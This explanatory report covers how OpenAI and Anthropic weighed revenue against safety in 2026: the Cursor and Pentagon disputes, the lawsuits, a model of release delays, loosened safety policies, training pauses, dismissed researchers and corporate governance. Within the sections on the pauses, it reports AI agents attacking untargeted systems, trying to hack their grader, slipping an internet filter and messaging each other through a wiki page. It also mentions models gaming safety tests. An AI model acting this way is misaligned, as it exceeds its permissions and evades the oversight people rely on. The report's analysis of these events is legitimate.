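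Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the two companies were talking. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". AI Central reports he has called distillation an industry standard.

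Musk's testimony is strong evidence that OpenAI's worry was real, but it doesn't rule out rivalry as a second motive. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July. OpenAI was therefore selling its models to a company that was helping to develop a competing one. OpenAI also gave the longest notice its contract allowed, so it evidently did not consider Cursor's use of its existing models an emergency. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own access keys, which limits how well the cut-off protects against distillation. The best test of OpenAI's reasons would be how it treats a customer that has broken similar terms but doesn't compete with it.

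Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, but if his 5% figure is right, neither company gave up much. Programmers who relied on the built-in version had to get access another way or switch to another model.

Anthropic responded by promising more computing for Claude inside Cursor, even though a rival owned Cursor. In 2025 it had restricted service to a tool that OpenAI was only considering buying. Claude already powered much of Cursor's usage, so Anthropic had a lot of sales to protect. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, Hindustan Times reports. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX. Anthropic might equally have expanded service because it had more capacity to spare than in 2025, or because it feared xAI less than OpenAI.

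### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude in classified systems, reportedly including during the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera.

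Negotiations over further use then broke down. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. In February, Anthropic refused a demand from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop those limits.

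Both sides had a serious argument. A model can be too unreliable for a use that is legal, and surveillance laws can lag behind what AI makes possible. A lab that agrees to every lawful use can no longer refuse in either case. The Pentagon cannot easily plan an operation around software whose maker may object to it, and it told the court that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations.

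On 3 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. The declaration let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the military.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and within days it amended the agreement to spell out limits on domestic surveillance. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

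On paper, OpenAI's limits closely resemble the ones Anthropic had refused to drop, but they may differ in substance. A ban on using a model "to direct" a weapon might still allow it to pick targets for a weapon that something else directs. The Pentagon might also have kept the right to decide what the words mean. Another possibility is that Anthropic's limits went further than the two it emphasised. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Or the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier that argued about them in public. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need the full contracts, including the terms on who decides whether a use breaks them.

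### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts worked from the same facts and reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
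| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking out | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation blocked permanently | Designation upheld |

The table draws mainly on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In California, Judge Rita Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, but did not allow it to respond to a contract dispute by telling military contractors to end even unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

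The appeals court needed only to find Hegseth's judgement reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the court pointed to two incidents. In one, Claude declined questions from a government agency's researchers, and in the other, Anthropic objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent.

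On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. However, three cases are not many, and full-court rehearings are rare. The upheld designation remains in force, but contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

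### What each company gained and lost

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, the contract would have been worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and about one day's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic estimates that the designation lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul, though a high estimate could help the company in its lawsuit. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warns that government attitudes could hurt its relations with customers, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports.

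Its sales still grew quickly, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second. They might have grown faster without the designation, but the company could evidently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer.

Sign-ups for Claude rose after the refusal became public. People who joined to show support may have stayed as paying subscribers, but Claude was growing so fast that some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. At an assumed $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 830,000 extra subscribers for a year to replace $200 million of revenue, and free users would add to its costs. Subscriptions supplied only about 17% of its revenue in 2025, so new subscribers could more easily make up for the loss of the contract than for billions in lost business sales.

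OpenAI gained a customer that its main rival had lost. It also took on a commitment that is hard for outsiders to check, because much of the military's use of AI is secret.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will give up some revenue to keep a usage limit. It kept its position even after the designation raised the cost well beyond one contract. But the refusal also had commercial benefits, and in February Anthropic may not have expected a penalty that the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon was also a small customer, so it remains unknown how Anthropic would respond to a company that supplied 12% of its revenue and wanted a similar exception.

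OpenAI's motives are harder to infer from this case. Taking a contract that a rival has refused looks like putting revenue first, but OpenAI did so without giving up the principle if its limits work as it describes. If the Pentagon can interpret those limits as it likes, OpenAI gave up more than it has acknowledged.

The appeals court's ruling also increases the revenue any lab risks by refusing the Pentagon. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A lab that refused could lose its sales to defence contractors as well as to the Pentagon itself.

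## Safety commitments when revenue is at stake

Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because its other customers were spending more every month. Holding back a new model costs a company more, because it delays sales to all its customers and may send some of them to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a new model in 2026, although both had earlier loosened their written rules on when they would do so.

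### A model of the decision to delay

Suppose a lab has a model ready to sell, and its safety team asks for six more weeks of testing. If the lab waits, it loses the profit it would have made in those weeks (lost margin) and the later profit from customers who switch to a rival and stay there (lost market position). In return, it lowers the chance of a serious accident. A lab that considers only its own finances will delay if:

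*drop in the chance of an accident × the lab's own loss from an accident > lost margin + lost market position*

In the invented example below, testing cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would cost the lab $20 billion and other people $100 billion.

| | For the lab | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the lab avoided (4% of $20 billion) | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Harm to others avoided (4% of $100 billion) | – | $4 billion |
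| Lost margin | –$0.6 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Lost market position | –$0.9 billion | – |
| Users' loss from waiting for a better model | – | –$1 billion |
| Total | –$0.7 billion | +$3.2 billion |
| Best choice | Release now | Delay |

The second column leaves out lost market position because a rival gains what the lab loses. The two answers differ mainly because the lab ignores the $4 billion of expected harm to other people.

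Either of two changes would make the lab delay. If the law made it pay more than 17.5% of other people's losses, its own expected harm would exceed the cost of waiting. If its rivals waited too, it would lose no market position, and the $0.8 billion benefit of waiting would exceed the remaining $0.6 billion cost. The labs' calls for an industry-wide slowdown rely on the second argument.

An accident could bring a lab legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers, according to an analyst named Rolfes in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic also warns investors that it may have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense", The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports.

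A company cannot pay out more than it has, and insurance may not cover the rest. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses that neither the company nor its insurers could cover.

Disclosing a danger can also reduce the company's legal liability. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says that disclosures cleared by the SEC limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes (Hindustan Times, *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). This is separate from its liability for faulty products. Warning investors therefore protects Anthropic a little without making anyone else safer. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti,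 2026) proposes a second prospectus covering the risks to the public.

The calculation also depends on who estimates the chance of an accident. If an optimistic product team thinks testing would lower that chance by only one percentage point, the expected harm avoided falls to $1.2 billion, and even the calculation that includes harm to the public favours releasing now. A lab can therefore release too early even if it counts that harm in full, because the people making the estimate want to launch.

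### Promises that the labs loosened

A lab can avoid having to weigh safety against revenue under pressure by promising in advance to stop. In September 2023, Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that committed it to pause development if its models became more capable than it could keep safe. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

itbb, in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, lists what replaced it. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, issues regular risk reports, and asks outside experts to review them in some cases. It presents some other safeguards as "industry-wide recommendations", which it thinks would keep risk low if every lab adopted them.

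Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexibility than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to be tempted. The usual argument for a binding safety rule is that a company should expect the same of itself.

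Kaplan's reason is still serious, because if careful labs stop and careless labs continue, the careless ones will build the most capable models. In the model's terms, Anthropic decided that the loss of market position outweighed the benefits of a pause. Market position brings a lab both money and influence over how others build AI, so a lab might have dropped the promise whether it cared only about safety or only about revenue.

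Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the history of the policy with Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion and removed it in the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that one caused the other. Anthropic attributes the removal to competition between labs, which also intensified over those years.

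Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of risk by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by then Anthropic had described the capabilities that would count as level four, but not the detailed tests meant to give early warning of them. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that it had revised the system in October 2024, seven months before the release. But the main list of policy versions on its website didn't mention the change, which appeared only in a marked-up copy.

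Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Its reasoning resembles Kaplan's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, OpenAI researchers argue that without common rules, careful companies will lose to reckless ones.

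This kind of exception ties a lab's standards to those of its least careful competitor. If several labs adopt it, one careless release could let all of them relax their standards, and each could truthfully say it was responding to the others. The public announcement would at least let outsiders see this happening.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the system grading them.

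On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached "critical", the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

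A second round of pauses followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

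On 28 September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in Dagens PS, gave safety as the reason. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in internal tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so it was launching new models again within two months. The launch doesn't show whether OpenAI had resumed all the work it paused. GPT-6.1 Astra might have helped OpenAI get closer to the revenue target it was missing in November, or disappointed customers as GPT-6.2 did.

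Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks over the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei later wrote that incidents at Anthropic happened partly because the company had failed to filter out broken environments. He called the incidents similar to OpenAI's but less serious.

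On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, moving the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

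UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that during the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

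Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough idea of what a six-week delay would cost. Its quarterly revenue rose by a little over $5 billion from the second to the third quarter of 2026. If all of that growth depended on new models, delaying it by six weeks would lower revenue by about $2.4 billion a quarter, or roughly 14% of the third-quarter figure. The true cost is probably smaller, because better sales and more computing capacity also contributed to the growth. The loss would also come later, since the model was far from ready for sale.

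Altman's decision on OpenAI's IPO concerned capital, not revenue. On 12 September he said OpenAI would not list in 2026 because everything happening in safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". But OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, Hindustan Times reports. It also wanted to see how investors received Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

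OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026, and waiting to go public has a financial cost. Amazon will invest $35 billion of its promised $50 billion only if OpenAI goes public or reaches AGI, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. In November, OpenAI raised about $11 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier seeking at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion.

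| Decision | Revenue at stake | Who decided | Rule or reason invoked | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI allows itself to match a rival's lower standards, April 2025 | Sales lost to a less careful rival | OpenAI | A rival's high-risk release | Strict rules may achieve little if rivals ignore them |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Sales of any model the old rule would have stopped | Anthropic | Rivals would not stop | Keeping its influence over the industry |
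| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | Later arrival of new models | OpenAI | Possible "critical" risk, then a need for new safeguards | The Hugging Face attack, later incidents, legal exposure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Up to seven weeks of sales before GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | Poor results in internal safety tests | Fear of another public incident |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments, summer | Later arrival of new models | Anthropic | Better alignment and security | Its own incidents, legal exposure |
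| Anthropic delays pretraining, autumn | Perhaps up to $2.4 billion a quarter, later on | Anthropic, announced by Amodei | "A higher standard of safety" | Protecting its model from theft, good publicity |
| OpenAI rules out a 2026 IPO, September | None directly, but new capital, including Amazon's | OpenAI, announced by Altman | An "ill-advised moment" | It was not ready, and could watch Anthropic's IPO first |

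Most of this restraint followed an incident. After an attack on another company's computers, a lab has more reason to expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so a lab that cared only about money might have paused too. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept delays after something goes wrong, but weaker evidence that they will do so to protect other people.

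Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. Even so, part of the work protects Anthropic's own property by making the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) harder to steal. A thief who copied them could sell the same product.

Anthropic provided a stronger example earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He has an interest in describing the sacrifice as large. But Anthropic gets most of its revenue from recent models, so four months without general sales of a leading one must have been expensive.

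Amodei listed Mythos among several costly choices in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. The others included strict filtering of biology questions, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's list included the rewritten scaling policy, the huge computing deals, and the share of AI development that Claude now leads. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi agrees that Amodei's choices had substantial costs, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. Both lists can be accurate, since a company can give up revenue in some decisions and pursue it in others.

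### Calls to slow down and the prospectus

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially for its IPO, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). According to Fudan University, Anthropic added that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic also released their most powerful models yet in the same fortnight.

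Amodei went further in September, writing that labs must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: labs would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, democratic countries would coordinate limits on progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Infobae objects that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

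Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the model, this is the case where every rival waits and no lab loses market position.

Anthropic tells investors much the same about acting alone, but puts more emphasis on the competitive disadvantage. It warns that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, Yeni Şafak reports. It also describes a "continuous and overlapping" series of new models as part of its business, according to Dagens PS. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another warning, that Anthropic "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

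After reading the whole filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, beyond letting in the evaluators. He also read its core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and took Anthropic to be saying that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic told investors that its business needs a kind of self-improvement that Amodei, its chief executive, had told the public in his September essay "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

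When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, it explained that the call to slow down applied to future models able to automate AI research completely, not to existing ones. This explanation is coherent and can partly reconcile the call with the release. It also leaves every product Anthropic currently sells unaffected.

Anthropic has since done slightly more on its own than thezvi expected. Besides delaying pretraining, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026).

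Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", Tech Trenches reports. The newsletter objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when to end the delay. The delay is probably real, since false statements in a prospectus expose a company to lawsuits. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, although Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given them the promised full access.

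Six weeks is also short given Anthropic's recent speedup. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A lab working twice as fast could stop completely for six weeks and still make about 77% more progress in a year than it used to.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also argues that a responsible lab can pull its competitors towards better practices, and can do so more strongly when it leads. This argument is hard to test because it makes nearly every commercial gain look like a gain for safety. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a lab that is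 behind. But Calvin cites an Anthropic comment from only weeks earlier that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's footnote is right, Anthropic could give up the lead and keep some of its influence over competitors.

OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs could raise the limit in stages after proving that their safeguards worked. Altman and Brockman didn't explain what should happen to a company that broke the limit. Three days later, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that revenue would be their main measure of success.

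A coordinated slowdown might also help the labs financially. UA.News reports an argument by Semafor's Reed Albergotti that each new model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would give investors a clearer path to profit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, which would reduce demand for the chips his company sells. These financial interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to judge the proposals by their content.

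### Whether safety sells

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it expects the market to reward safe and reliable AI. If that is true, much of the conflict between revenue and safety disappears. But Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety work uses a lot of resources with an unclear return, Dagens PS reports.

Amodei's evidence comes mostly from hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers. Competition for scarce researchers probably rewards a reputation for safety, since many researchers care about safety and can judge it better than most customers can.

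Business customers will pay for safety if a failure would hurt them and they can tell safer models from riskier ones before buying.

| Failure | Who suffers most | Can the buyer check? | Does preventing it help sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misreads contracts | The customer | Yes, by testing it | Yes |
| An agent deletes or leaks company files | The customer and its clients | Partly | Usually |
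| A model helps a stranger plan a biological attack | The public | Hardly | Little |
| A model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Possibly everyone | No | Little |
| Strict filters block legitimate research | The customer | Yes | No, looser filters would sell better |

The argument works best for ordinary reliability and fails for the dangers that safety frameworks mainly address. Even the lab may be unable to verify that it has prevented those dangers. Anthropic says that models' awareness of being tested severely limits its ability to judge how safe they are. Anthropic also uses new models internally before selling them, and at that stage customers have no purchase to withhold.

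Product quality seems to have mattered more to business customers in the summer of 2026 than a safety incident did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If customers strongly preferred safer suppliers, Anthropic should have gained, but its quarterly sales growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Thezvi blames this partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. This is only rough evidence, because Anthropic had incidents of its own and large companies take time to change supplier.

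Customers also reward labs for releasing models quickly. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. A lab that spent an extra six months testing each model would release it at an age when most of its customers now switch to something newer.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced its pretraining delay, which added about $3.5 billion to the value of Amodei's own stake. But the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. A broker also began recommending them. Tech Trenches notes that the shares had risen only about 7% that morning, and that it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the essay. The rise is decent evidence that investors thought a six-week delay would cost little, but it doesn't show how they would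 react to a delay of a year.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees can often see whether a lab tests its models carefully, even when customers cannot. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, reportedly after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter about the case that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman on 29 October.

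OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

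Disappearing messages make both accounts hard to check. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and even a company that had done nothing wrong might worry about staff sending disappearing messages to an outsider. But employees who fear for their jobs might also use them to discuss a danger without revealing secrets. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated staff who sent such messages to people outside AI safety, such as recruiters or investors.

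The lawmakers also allege in their letter that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, which cites *The New York Times*, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

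If the account is accurate, it is among the best evidence that a release schedule weakened a safety measure at a frontier lab, because the executives gave the schedule as their reason before anything had gone wrong. But the public has the account only third-hand, and a lab can have reasons besides revenue to ship on time. The full messages would show what the executives knew about the danger and whether they offered any other way to monitor the tests.

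On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that in a replay of the events, its new monitoring system had flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours in advance. A replay is easier than a live test because OpenAI already knew what the system should find. But if the result holds up, better monitoring might have given staff more than a day to stop the agents, which would suggest that the employees' warnings were well founded.

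The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until it has independent oversight. Outsiders have reason to want such a promise, because the public learned from Reuters that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki page to exchange messages. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it had known about this and had not reported it (Forlini, 2026, *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*).

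## Boards, trusts and foundations that can overrule management

The OpenAI employees who reportedly warned about poor monitoring raised their concerns with executives who had a release schedule to meet. OpenAI has a non-profit foundation above management, and Anthropic has a trust, either of which could side with employees in such a dispute. Ordinary investors do not choose the members of either body. Both bodies act mainly by choosing directors, so their influence depends partly on directors' legal duties.

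### What the balancing duty requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's commercial company. Both must balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. B Lab's *The rise of benefit corporations* notes that this duty covers ordinary decisions such as setting wages or choosing a factory site. At a lab, it also covers the decision to release a model.

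Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors of a public benefit corporation satisfy their duty to balance profit with other interests if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of sound judgement would approve. A board that has heard good arguments for and against six more weeks of testing can therefore lawfully approve or reject the extra testing. Under the same section, a director's shares in the company do not by themselves create a conflict of interest unless they would at an ordinary corporation. A director whose wealth rises with every launch does have a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition.

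Directors of an ordinary corporation can also delay a product by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more in the long run. The benefit corporation form makes more difference when the company is for sale. Suppose one bidder offers $110 a share and plans to disband the safety team, while another offers $100 and would keep it. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who have decided to sell control generally have to seek the best price. Susan Mac Cormac of the law firm Morrison Foerster told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that a benefit corporation's board can refuse the higher bid, and in many cases must, if it believes the bidder would abandon the public benefit.

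Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367, they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's IPO therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. At the closing price of $106.45 on 30 November, about 18,800 shares would be enough. OpenAI is still private, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, which is worth $25 billion at the company's $1.25 trillion valuation.

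Shareholders usually benefit from extra revenue, so few have a reason to complain that a board pursued too much of it. A pension fund might, if it feared that an accident at one lab would damage its other investments. People harmed by a model may have other legal claims, but they cannot sue over how the board balanced profit against the public benefit. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Project Liberty quotes, calls the obligations of benefit corporations "for all practical purposes, unenforceable". This is slightly too strong for a listed company, but even there a plaintiff would have to show much more than that the board made the wrong choice.

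This corporate form therefore protects directors who want to hold back a model, but puts little pressure on others to do so. Anthropic added its trust to influence what kind of directors it gets.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of shares, which it describes on the cover page of its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
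|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company the seven founders own | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

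Financial Express reports the 49.9% figure and says each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority decides, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders who agree can therefore win any ordinary shareholder vote, even if every other shareholder opposes them.

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, Stokel-Walker reports, and the founders' votes decide the other three. Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' voting power. Anthropic warned investors that the arrangement could obstruct a merger, a takeover offer or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

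The Class F share pays nothing, but the founders who control it have a large financial stake in the company. At the end of September, they held about 1.7 billion other shares, including some options. At the IPO price, those were worth roughly $141 billion, or a little over 9% of the company, although the founders have pledged most of this to charity. Their control protects them from investors who want faster growth, but they could still want it themselves.

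If Amazon or Google sells its Class N shares to an unconnected buyer, the shares generally convert into Class A shares and gain votes, but those votes are still part of the same 49.9%.

### The trustees and their powers

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described five financially disinterested members whose power over the board would start small and grow to a majority. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' part in choosing them could help preserve the mission but also cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

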